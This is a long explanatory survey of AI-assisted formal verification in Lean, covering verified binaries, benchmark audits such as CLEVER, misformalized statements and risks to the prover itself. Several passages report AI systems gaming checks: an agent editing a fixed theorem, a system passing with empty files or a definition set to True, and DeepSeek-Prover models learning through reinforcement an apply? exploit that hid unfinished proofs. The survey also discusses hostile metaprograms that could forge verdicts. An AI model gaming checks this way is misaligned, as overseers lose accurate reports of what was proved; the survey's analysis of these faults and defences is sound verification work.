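The proofs are very long. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title. One program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). People have to examine the theorem statements and the model of the computer, but not the proofs.

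Trying to prove that a program never crashes exposes bugs, because no such proof exists if some input crashes it. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to change a library first, the theorem covers the changed version, so users benefit only once they install the fix. The figure of 239 counts only successes, as Claude failed to verify some targets. Anthropic is publishing their specifications, along with the proofs for targets that needed no changes, and has invited others to check the work.

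The model leaves out threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) and faulty hardware, and it fixes the amount of memory. Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. A proof about the RISC-V program is strong evidence that the C source has no such bugs, but it does not prove this for the version on a laptop. The two versions can differ because C leaves the effect of some operations undefined, and compilers for different processors can treat those operations differently. Many libraries also include hand-written routines for particular processors, which the RISC-V version would not contain.

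Two smaller results from the project concern more than crashes. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for the format, which the round-trip theorem about the Lean version does not establish. Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and verified it with Verus. Python has no official formal definition to verify against, so the researchers compared the interpreter with CPython, the program that runs most Python code, on 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

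### Machine code that people run

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to extend binary verification beyond RISC-V to ordinary computers. Two security firms, Zellic and V12, used AI models with expert guidance to build a Lean model of x86, the processor design in most servers and many laptops. Their first proof covers a Linux process from the moment the kernel starts it until it exits.

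Ordinary Linux programs use the C library glibc, while the Anthropic programs used a simpler one called musl. With glibc on x86, a simple C program executes about ten times as many different instructions before its own code begins, partly because glibc selects routines optimized for the particular processor. The routine that compares two strings has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version of musl and 316 in the version of glibc that Leip's team had to handle.

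The theorem covers every run that reaches the program's main function. A run may crash during glibc's startup, but the theorem limits what it can do before crashing, such as what it can print. The team also assumes one specific processor model, no interference from outside the process and a kernel that never refuses a request for memory. The program is single-threaded. It is also statically linked, so the proof does not cover the usual arrangement in which programs share one copy of glibc.

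Google DeepMind has proved much richer properties of real machine code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) verifies parts of the unmodified code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messenger's protocol, as compiled for the ARM processors found in most phones. Its theorems include forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes secure again some time after such a theft. Proofs like these have to assume that the underlying encryption is hard to break.

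Fuzz testing could not have established these properties. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and separate agents then worked on the proofs without supervision. They produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's functions line by line from C source, rather than machine code, into Lean. An agent tests each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent must approve the work. By November the project had 4,071 approved functions, about 16% of CPython, and 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The agents had also produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

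These theorems are about the copies, so they leave the translation gap that de Moura wants to avoid. The tests narrow the gap but are likely to miss mistakes in rare cases, where Andrews and Zhang also expect most of CPython's own bugs. The method clearly works for finding bugs, because anyone can confirm a crash in real Python. Tolmach and Klaus note that a formal model can be worth the effort even before the code is fully verified, because developers can use it as a reference for later tests.

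### Radix and the multiplication by zero

*Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, March 2026) presents Radix, a small programming language with loops, arrays and functions. Ten Claude agents built it inside Lean in one weekend. It has about 7,400 lines, with 52 theorems and no `sorry`. De Moura wrote none of the code, but he helped one stuck agent by telling it to read the documentation for the `grind` tactic.

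The agents first wrote a short list of rules that define what Radix programs mean. One rule determines how an assignment changes the values of variables. They also wrote an interpreter, which runs programs, and proved that it agrees with the rules exactly. A long proof shows that in programs that pass a check on array ownership, a variable that owns an array always points to memory still in use.

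Five theorems cover optimizations, which rewrite a program to make it faster. One of these, constant folding, does arithmetic in advance and simplifies expressions. It can replace `e + 0` with `e`, for instance. Replacing `e * 0` with `0` looks just as safe, but it isn't, because `e` may fail. Suppose that `arr` is an array with ten elements, numbered 0 to 9, and that `arr[3]` is 1:

| e | Value of `e * 0` | Value after the rewrite |
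|---|---|---|
| `5` | 0 | 0 |
| `arr[3]` | 0 | 0 |
| `arr[12]` | fails | 0 |

In the last row, the original program stops at a faulty array access, but the rewritten program keeps running. A test suite would catch this only if it included a test that multiplies a failing expression by zero, which few people would think to write.

An agent trying to prove the two expressions equal has to consider the case where `e` fails to evaluate. Lean represents a failed evaluation as `none` and a successful one with the value 0 as `some 0`. The proof splits on whether `e` has a value. If it does, both sides evaluate to 0. Otherwise, the remaining goal is `none = some 0`, which is false, and the agent can see from it what went wrong. Even rewriting `e + 0` to `e` needs a condition. If `e` is a truth value, the addition fails but `e` alone does not, so the optimizer first has to establish that `e` is a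 number.

Whether a proof catches the mistake depends on what the agent tries to prove. Under the constant-folding theorem in de Moura's slides, if the original program runs to a result, the optimized program reaches the same result. A program that fails has no result, so the theorem places no condition on its optimized version. Replacing `e * 0` with `0` would therefore be acceptable by this standard. De Moura rejects the rewrite because he applies a stricter standard, which requires the two expressions to behave alike even when they fail. Neither standard is wrong in itself, and C compilers routinely use the looser one when a program does something undefined. A reader told only that an optimization is "verified" cannot tell which standard the proof used.

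Radix shows that agents can design a small language and prove substantial theorems about it without a person helping to write them. But Radix was unusually convenient to verify because the agents chose its rules themselves. They had no outside standard to meet and could avoid features that made proofs awkward, which they couldn't do with existing software. De Moura reports that Claude avoided monadic code, a common style in Lean for programs with side effects.

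### Specifications taken from the source

In program translation, the original program already determines what the new one has to do. The company Theorem used this in *lf-lean*, in which AI models translated *Logical Foundations*, the first volume of *Software Foundations*, from Rocq into Lean. The models translated all 1,276 definitions and theorem statements, but not the textbook's proofs.

For each item, a tool called rocq-dove generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. A model writes the Lean version, another tool converts it back to Rocq, and the model proves in Rocq that the result is equivalent to the original. Two data types count as equivalent if functions in each direction between them undo each other. For example, a Rocq type with the seven days of the week is equivalent to a Lean type with the seven days.

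This definition would be useless for theorems. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so any two true propositions are equivalent under it, and "true" would be an acceptable translation of "my compiler is correct". The tool therefore also requires the parts of a statement to correspond. This one requirement fixes the flaw for every translation, and without it all 1,276 checks would have been nearly worthless.

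The models completed 97% of the items without help. Six very hard items blocked another 33, which the models finished after people solved the six in about 15 hours. Over 90% of the items depend on earlier ones, and the models never succeeded when they attempted more than nine dependencies at once. They succeeded by translating one item at a time, relying on the finished translations of everything that item used.

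Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 years for the same work, and reports a speed-up of 350 times. The saving is surely large, but the figure of 350 is not a measurement, because nobody has done the work by hand. The 15 hours also exclude the time spent building rocq-dove. The figure would be more meaningful if the company used the tool on several other Rocq projects, since the building time would then be spread over all of them.

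In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) set out to verify eight pieces of production Rust code from two cryptographic toolkits, Plonky3 and RISC Zero. The toolkits let a computer show, with a short cryptographic certificate, that it ran a program correctly. In the pipeline, a tool (Aeneas or Hax) translates the Rust code into Lean functions, engineers state what the functions should do, people and AI provers write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them.

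One of the functions computes how far to shrink a problem in a single round by taking the smallest of up to three numbers. For example, if the problem has height 10, the final height is 4, the next input arrives at height 7 and the cap is 2, the numbers are 6, 3 and 2, so the function returns 2. In February 2026, the AI prover Aleph proved two theorems about the function that had previously ended in `sorry`. The first is that the result never exceeds the cap, and the second is that it never exceeds the distance to the final height. As printed in the paper, the second theorem covers only the case in which no further input arrives.

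These bounds are useful, but a function that always returned 0 would satisfy both, and the problem would then never shrink. A much stronger theorem in the same project equates a Rust function with a step in the mathematical definition of the protocol. The AI provers did not prove that theorem alone, because it required carefully chosen lemmas from algebra. Klaus and colleagues also had to find loop invariants by hand. Two AI-written theorems and some informal trials are weak evidence about AI provers in general, and this evidence is already dated. The Anthropic proofs cover compiled programs full of loops, so Claude must have found many invariants by October.

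Readers must still trust the translation from Rust. Klaus and colleagues note that independent researchers have found Rust code that Hax translates incorrectly, and their own work uses only simple functions that Hax translates reliably. In a related proof about SP1, another system of this kind, the Ethereum Foundation says readers must also trust the extraction from Rust.

### seL4's 20 person-years

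The usual yardstick for the cost of verification is seL4, the operating system kernel whose developers proved it correct in Isabelle. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the figures: 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. In the post it summarizes, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would "totally change the economics" of such work. The 2026 projects bear this out, but they have not repeated seL4 at a lower price, because they proved other things:

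| Project | Code the theorems are about | Main property | Main assumptions, besides the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | The kernel does what its specification requires | C compiler, hardware, some assembly code |
| zlib in Lean | A new Lean program | Decompression recovers the data | Input under one gibibyte; Lean's compiler and runtime |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 compiled test programs | The program exits normally | Input under 64 MB; one thread; models of RISC-V and Linux |
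| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Machine code of libsignal | Forward secrecy, authentication and others | Model of the ARM processor; hardness of the encryption |
| Radix | A new language | Optimizations preserve results | Rules written by the agents |
| lf-lean | A textbook's definitions and statements | The translation means the same | The tool that converts Lean back to Rocq |

The seL4 theorem implies that the C code never crashes and that each operation has the effect the specification describes. The Anthropic theorems for 239 programs provide only the first kind of guarantee, except where the tests contain assertions.

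Proof length is not a useful way to compare them. At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines per person per year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. But people would have written far shorter proofs, and no one would have paid a team to reason about machine code one instruction at a time. The estimate reflects how easy it has become to produce proof text more than how much work Claude replaced.

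A smaller project allows a fairer comparison with human experts. Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, prove the correctness of one stage of CertiRocq, a verified compiler for programs written in Rocq. Human experts had earlier spent several months on the proof for a closely related stage. Claude finished in 94.5 hours, with guidance from Paraskevopoulou but no human-written proof code. Its proof has about 6,000 lines, compared with 4,200 for the human one. Both proofs show that the translated program behaves like the original. The comparison still favors Claude, because it had the experts' proof as a template, while the experts had to work out the technique themselves.

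Much of the remaining human work is deciding what to prove and describing the machine on which the program runs. The Signal proofs rely on 26,000 trusted lines, three times the length of seL4's entire C code. Later projects can reuse the part that describes the ARM processor, but people have to write and read the specifications of Signal's security for Signal alone.

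## Audits of what the proved statement says

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement. It has no access to the theorem a mathematician had in mind or the behavior a programmer wanted, so a flawless proof can establish the wrong thing. Buzzard gives a two-line example on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Slightly reworded, it reads:

```lean
def FermatStatement : Prop :=
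  ∀ k x y z : ℕ, 2 < k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

Lean accepts a definition of Fermat's Last Theorem that lets x, y and z be any natural numbers, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition should require x, y and z to be positive.

An error that makes a statement false does limited damage, because nobody can prove the statement, and an agent that tries will probably find the counterexample. Errors that make a statement too easy are more dangerous, since the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look again. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) has an example of each, based on the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum. Without the word "nonempty", the theorem is false, because an empty set has no points. With the quantifiers in the wrong order, it states only that for every point y there is a point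 x where the function is at least as large as at y, which is always true because x can be y. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of an AI system's formalizations changed the meaning.

### Ways to prove the wrong thing

Many errors come from edge cases. A Lean function has to return a value for every input, so 1/0 is 0, the square root of a negative number is 0, and 2 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes a session with an AI agent in which the seventh root of 12 appeared as `(12 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 7)`. Lean treated `1 / 7` as division of natural numbers, which gives 0, so the expression equals 1.

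A theorem is vacuous if nothing satisfies its hypotheses, because it is then true but never applies. In one specification in the CLEVER benchmark, missing parentheses make a rule for sorting a list apply only when a certain sum is both odd and even, so any output passes. A theorem can also assume its own conclusion. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) openly lists eleven entries with this fault. Each takes as input an object that already contains the textbook's conclusion, and the proof simply extracts it.

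A theorem's name is also no guarantee of what it states. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, it is easy to define a complicated statement, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an automatic system whose flawed formalizations kept passing its checks in new ways. In the first run, all five of its formalizations were empty files, which compile without errors. Once the developers required a definition, the system defined `CongruentNumber` as `True`. Later it produced a correct definition with no theorem, and a theorem that covered only one direction of an "if and only if".

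### Buzzard's four questions

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with results by its models, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Many of them came with Lean code. Five weeks later, Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any such code:

- Does the Lean statement match the one in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
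- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Software can do most of the checking for the last three questions. Compiling may take a large computer. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he refused to make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Tools such as comparator help with the third question by checking that the proved theorem matches a trusted statement, including its definitions. Independent checkers help with the fourth. That question became urgent after an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture got past the kernel in July 2026 (de Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026).

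Good answers to these three questions reveal little about the first. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on a website written by AI models, applies all four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. After repairs to two files, six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen descriptions on the site had overstated what the files prove.

Buzzard counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's collection that come with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code doesn't prove the conjecture, only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard still calls an impressive achievement.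 He has no reason to think that the remaining code would fail any of his tests, but for many papers nobody had yet done all of them.

A more recent release has a similar gap. In December 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean checked one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim.

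Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten projects on Prove2Me, the platform that the Fermat agents used. All ten concern faster ways to multiply large integers. The platform listed five as proved, but only three establish the full claim. The other two cover fixed numerical cases. Three of the unfinished projects come from proposals that depend on five unproved assumptions, which the formal targets leave out. One person judged all the statements, so a second auditor might classify some of them differently.

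Even when the main statements match, the Lean code may not support the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written proof gives a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean lemma is weaker because it needs five, and its proof is different. The theorem is still correct, because Lean checked a complete proof of it, but anyone who reuses the written lemma can't rely on that check.

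Bastounis and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for a Lean version, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this version, although the original proof was wrong.

### The classification of finite simple groups

The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Their classification lists several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof that the list is complete. Buzzard writes on Xena that the file with the final statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that fix the theorem's meaning, including definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which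 Mathlib does not yet define. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully.

He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. But it is good evidence against only some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, a real sporadic group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. If a definition let in extra groups, however, the theorem would be weaker but still provable. In the extreme case, a definition that fits every finite simple group would make the theorem trivial.

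An open conjecture has no proof, so even this evidence is missing. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib.

### An audit of CLEVER

CLEVER's problems are much simpler, and people wrote its specifications, but Sosso, Arora and Spitters found faults in half of those specifications (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026). They tested all 161 problems with three agents: Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and OpenHands running the open model Kimi K2.5.

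For each problem, an agent wrote a specification from the English description. A fresh agent then tried to prove it equivalent to CLEVER's reference specification. If it could not, it had to report whether it had simply failed to find a proof, whether one of the specifications was wrong, or whether both were reasonable readings of the English. It had to support any claim of an error or a second reading with an argument or a counterexample. In early runs Kimi often altered fixed parts of the file, for instance by adding a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove, so the researchers added a check that restored the original text.

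Sosso and colleagues ran Claude with three different sets of instructions, merged the results into one verdict per problem, and inspected Claude's work by hand:

| Verdict | Problems |
|---|---|
| The reference is wrong | 80 |
| The reference relies on a faulty helper function | 1 |
| Both specifications are defensible | 13 |
| Claude proved the two equivalent, and no run found a fault | 65 |
| Claude produced no valid specification | 2 |

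CLEVER's creators reviewed every reported fault and accepted them all, which makes the figure of 80 unusually solid. The faults fall into these groups, with five specifications counted twice because they have two faults:

| Fault | Specifications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "And" in place of "if … then", or a similar slip | 15 | Remainder after division by p: no program passes when p is 0 |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | Area of a triangle: any answer passes unless the side is 0 |
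| Requirements on invalid inputs | 7 | Text in a fixed format: no program passes on malformed text |
| Lean's default values and number types | 11 | Counting vowels: Lean takes the first letter of an empty text to be A |
| Conditions that are trivially true | 5 | Longest text in a list: the requirement to be longest has no effect |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | Encrypting a message: the specification describes decryption |
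| Missing or excessive conditions | 14 | Sum of four positive even numbers: zeros count |

The first example shows how small such a mistake can be. In simplified form:

```
written:   p > 0 ∧ result = 2^n % p
meant:     p > 0 → result = 2^n % p
```

The first line requires both that p is positive and that the answer is right, so no program can satisfy it when the input is 0. The second requires the right answer whenever p is positive. Of the 80 faulty references, 48 misuse Lean, and most of the others misstate the task. Claude's own specifications rarely misused Lean. When they were wrong, they usually left out a condition.

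Four problems are impossible for other reasons. One requires proving the Collatz conjecture, and another requires proving that there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers. Both were open problems. A third uses the faulty helper function. The fourth requires a rational root of a polynomial, but x³ + 2 has none.

### Why equivalence did not settle it

When the reference is wrong, CLEVER's equivalence test rejects correct specifications and accepts those with the same mistake. It accepted such a specification three times. Claude also proved programs correct against 34 of the 81 references that were wrong or relied on the faulty helper.

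The test also rejects sound specifications based on a different reading of the English. Claude wrote valid specifications for 78 of the 80 problems with a sound reference, but matched the reference on only 65. Detailed guidance and test cases barely helped. Sosso and colleagues then asked Claude to list every reasonable reading of the 105 problems it had not matched with guidance. It wrote 290 specifications, of which 15 matched.

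The form of the theorem leaves another gap. CLEVER asks for a proof of

```
∀ f, (∀ x, P f x) ↔ (∀ x, Q f x)
```

Specifications P and Q count as equivalent here if the programs that meet P on every input are the same ones that meet Q on every input. Suppose P requires the result x + 1 and Q requires 2x, but each also contains a contradiction when x is 0. Then no program meets either specification on every input, so the two count as equivalent even though they require different results for almost every input. Claude proved two such equivalences. Comparing P and Q separately for each input and output would prevent this, as would requiring each specification to have a program that meets it.

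Claude met CLEVER's official standard, which requires an accepted specification and a proved program, on at most 59 problems. When programs had to meet only the agent's own valid specification, it succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible problems. The second figure is weaker evidence than the list of faults because it depends on the agents' judgment of what is valid, but it suggests that much of the benchmark's remaining difficulty came from its references.

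### What catches a wrong statement

Expert reading works well for short statements that use Mathlib's definitions. Mathlib's maintainers had already checked its statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so reviewers of the 2026 proof only had to confirm that the proof was of that statement. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that about ten hours of classes were enough preparation to check formal versions of Taylor's own papers with confidence. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) reduces the reading further by showing each Lean hypothesis beside the assumption it represents, so authors can compare them without reading the proofs. A checklist can also help, such as the one in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which covers extra hypotheses, changed quantifiers and weakened conclusions.

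Half of the specifications in CLEVER were wrong even though a second person had reviewed each one, so careful readers can miss errors. Reading 5,600 lines of definitions is much harder than reviewing one of those specifications.

Proving test facts is more practical for long definitions. A congruent number is the area of a right triangle with rational sides; 5 is one and 1 is not. If `CongruentNumber` is mistakenly defined as `True`, one can still prove that 5 is congruent but not that 1 isn't, so the tests have to include cases that shouldn't satisfy the definition. For a sporadic group, one could prove that the definition gives a group of the known size. None of these audits measured how many errors such tests catch, and a definition can pass them all and still be wrong in other cases.

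There is better evidence for comparing a statement with a second, independent formalization. GPT-5.4 found 72 of CLEVER's 81 faulty entries by comparing specifications, but only 41 by trying to prove programs correct against the reference specifications. Proofs miss many faults because a program can satisfy a wrong specification. A comparison shows only that two formalizations differ, so someone still has to work out which is wrong.

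Running specifications on examples takes few resources but found far fewer errors. Earlier researchers had tested CLEVER's specifications on automatically generated inputs and flagged only 18 of the 161 problems. Examples can still catch an error that two formalizations share. In one case, GPT-5.4 had reproduced a mistake in the reference, and test cases exposed it in a later run. Statements about real numbers or infinite sets usually can't be run.

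Results for AI judges vary widely. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts did not count toward the merged list, together identified 77 of the 81 faulty entries. GPT-5.4 also wrongly flagged eight sound references, five of them in problems where both readings were defensible. To check whether the models had seen CLEVER in training, Sosso and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, which has an earlier training cutoff. In a random sample of 16 problems, it found seven of the nine faults and raised no false alarms.

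These agents could use Lean and had to justify their verdicts. Models that only compare texts seem less reliable. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool in which a model judges whether Lean statements match a paper's theorems. According to Mickus and Petkevičius, 17.9% of the matches that Gemini 3.8 Flash reported were weakened statements. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognized only 52.4% of the theorems that had a match. *M2F* (2026), a system for formalizing textbooks, uses AI reviewers only to sort statements for a human expert, because the reviewers may miss the same errors as the translator.

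Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. Models can still handle most ordinary texts well, but no automatic check can be complete. The source may also be wrong. Of the 227 textbook statements used in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 18 were false as printed or had lost necessary context. An auditor then has to decide whether a faithful translation should keep the error.

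Models can point out such choices, but a person who knows the purpose of the theorem or program has to make them. In CLEVER's polynomial problem, for instance, the agents required an exact root because the description specified a root. The reference accepts an approximate root, within a tolerance that is not in the description. Whether that tolerance is small enough depends on how the answer will be used.

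## Risks when AI extends the prover it works in

An auditor who compares a Lean statement with its source assumes that Lean reads the statement in the usual way. An AI agent can change that. Users can add tactics, notation and other extensions in the same files as their theorems, and much of Lean is itself written in Lean, so an agent can alter the tool that checks its work. The danger depends on which part it alters:

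| What the agent changes | Harmless example | Worst outcome | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | A tactic that tries several others in turn | Wasted time and failed proofs | The kernel |
| Notation, macros, instances, definitions | A short symbol for a common operation | A theorem that means something other than it appears to | A fixed statement file, human review |
| Code that runs during checking | A search for risky divisions | Stolen files or a forged verdict | Isolation, a recheck in a separate process |
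| Kernel, compiler, runtime, checking scripts | Faster loading of libraries | False theorems accepted, verified programs that misbehave | Human review, independent checkers |

### Tactics

A new tactic is the safest extension. If an agent writes one that tries `ring`, `linarith` and `grind` in turn, the kernel still checks the proof term it produces. A faulty tactic can fail on goals it should prove, run for hours or produce a term too large to check. Time and memory limits contain most of these problems, and none of them will make a sound kernel accept a false theorem.

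Tactics such as `native_decide` require more trust because they rely on compiled code. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman note in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) that compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False` this way. Models use the tactic even when ordinary tactics would work. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof outline that uses it to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. Listing the axioms a theorem depends on shows when its proof has used such a tactic.

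### Notation, instances and definitions

The elaborator translates a statement before the kernel checks it, and an agent can change that translation by adding notation or instances. Notation determines which function a symbol stands for, and an instance determines which operation Lean uses for a particular type, such as how to add two matrices. Mathlib's contributors routinely add both, but an agent can also use them to give an existing symbol a new meaning.

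In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion thread about the prover of that name, a Lean user redefined the square root notation so that the root of any number was the number itself, then proved that the square root of 2 is 2. The kernel was right to accept the proof, because under the new notation the statement meant only that 2 equals 2. Listing the proof's axioms would not have revealed the change either, since the proof used none.

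Another user ran the example through SafeVerify, which rejected it. According to Reservoir, Lean's package registry, SafeVerify takes two compiled files. The first contains the required statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the second contains the submission. SafeVerify checks that the second file proves the theorem in the first and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The agent cannot edit the first file, so any notation the agent defines has no effect there.

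This works only if someone other than the agent has written the statement. An agent that develops a new theory also writes the definitions, so a person has to read them. The agent can use any notation inside a proof, because only the resulting term matters.

### Code that runs while Lean checks a file

Lean runs tactics and other metaprograms while it checks a file, so checking someone else's proof means running their code. This code can read and write files or start other programs, with the same permissions as whoever started Lean.

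Most such code is useful. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote metaprograms that search benchmark statements for common mistakes, such as a division whose divisor might be zero. The programs first try to prove that the divisor is not zero and warn only if they fail. They produced 4,833 findings in about 10,000 problems, though many of these problems are versions of the same problem in different copies of a benchmark. For about 400 of the findings, the programs could demonstrate the fault.

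A hostile metaprogram could delete files, steal passwords or tamper with the program that reports the verdict. One user in Jiang's thread thought a model was very unlikely to do this because the training data would contain no examples. Alex Meiburg replied that models have certainly seen Lean code that communicates with the operating system. During training, a model might call an outside program to calculate a number, find that this works, and later use the same ability to "fix" a failing test. The first user accepted the argument. Nobody in the discussion knew of a case, but coding agents now routinely run commands on their computers, so a lack of skill no longer prevents such attacks.

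A sandbox limits the damage an agent's code can do by restricting which files and programs it can reach. Another safeguard is to recheck the proof in a separate process that reads the finished terms as data and runs none of the agent's code. According to the Lean manual, this protects against metaprograms that add unchecked theorems. But Lean's simpler rechecking tool, lean4checker, does not validate the format of the compiled files it reads, so a specially crafted file could cause it to give a wrong result.

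The tool comparator uses both safeguards. According to its page on Reservoir, users still have to rely on the sandbox holding, the account having no special privileges, and the kernel being correct. If users turn on a second kernel, only one of the two has to be correct. They also must not have compiled the submitted file beforehand, because its code could have altered the trusted statement.

### The kernel, the compiler and the checking scripts

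Changes to the prover's own programs affect every proof that people check with them. A faulty change to the kernel could make Lean accept false theorems, though independent checkers can catch this. A faulty change to the compiler or runtime could make a verified program misbehave. Independent checkers can't catch that because they don't run compiled programs, so people have to review and test such changes. Many other changes are harmless. For example, Shen and Shi modified Lean's server so that all branches of a search share one loaded library, which affects only speed as long as the kernel still checks the finished proof.

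Checking scripts get less attention than kernels, although in most experiments they determine what counts as a proof. A script may search Lean's messages for errors and `sorry` warnings, and accept any proof that produces neither. If Lean fails to print the warning for an unfinished proof, the script accepts that proof.

### Training that rewards false proofs

A weak script matters most in reinforcement learning, because training reinforces anything that earns a reward. In *AI + metaprogramming* (Windham, 2023), another discussion among Lean users, one participant predicted that "cheat detection" would play a big role. Such detection would have to cover the whole checker that gives the model feedback, not just the kernel.

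For *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. Each proof earned a reward of 1 if it passed the check and 0 otherwise. In each round the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in total, so a trick that passed the check even once could become more common in later rounds.

The first version of the paper reported that the smaller model had unexpectedly solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger one had not, which raised the total from 49 to 62. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the model had discovered, an unusual way of handling the sizes of finite sets.

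Within a day, a reader noticed that both printed examples relied on `apply?`. This command helps people write proofs by searching the library for lemmas that might apply. If none finishes the goal, it fills the gap with a placeholder equivalent to `sorry`. Lean normally warns about the placeholder, but in Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek used, certain combinations of `apply?` with other features suppressed the warning, and Lean dropped the theorem without an error message. The kernel never accepted these proofs, but DeepSeek's check apparently relied on Lean's messages.

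Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, worked out which checks would have caught the problem:

| Check | Result for the false proofs |
|---|---|
| Building the file | No error |
| Rechecking the compiled file | No error, because the theorem is not in it |
| Listing the theorem's axioms | Lean reports that the theorem does not exist |
| Comparing with a fixed statement | The required theorem is missing |

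The axiom list would have exposed the missing theorems, although it is meant to reveal uses of `sorry`. A separate fault in Lean 4.19 had the opposite effect. The build reported an error, but the list showed no axioms for a theorem without a proof. Checking both the build result and the axiom list catches both faults.

The effect on DeepSeek's main results was small. Users found three false proofs, one for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, rechecked the larger model's 49 proofs with SafeVerify, and all passed. Two of the statements were much easier than intended, and after corrections the total was 47.

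According to a user in Jiang's thread, the revised paper acknowledges that the smaller model used the fault on several problems but says the larger model's proofs do not use it. The second claim is doubtful, because the false miniF2F proof was in a published set of solutions that apparently came from the larger model. When DeepSeek revised the paper, it removed that proof and lowered one of the larger model's results from 18 problems to 17.

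There is good reason to infer that the models learned this trick through reinforcement learning. The reward would have encouraged it, and Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous model, had never seen `apply?` in that model's proofs.

Later papers describe the fault inconsistently. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) calls it a compiler vulnerability, but it was in the part of Lean that processes source files and reports messages. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it affected all versions before 4.20, but users could reproduce it only up to 4.12. They also list it among the problems that comparator does not address, but SafeVerify, which like comparator checks a submission against a fixed statement, rejected the false miniF2F proof.

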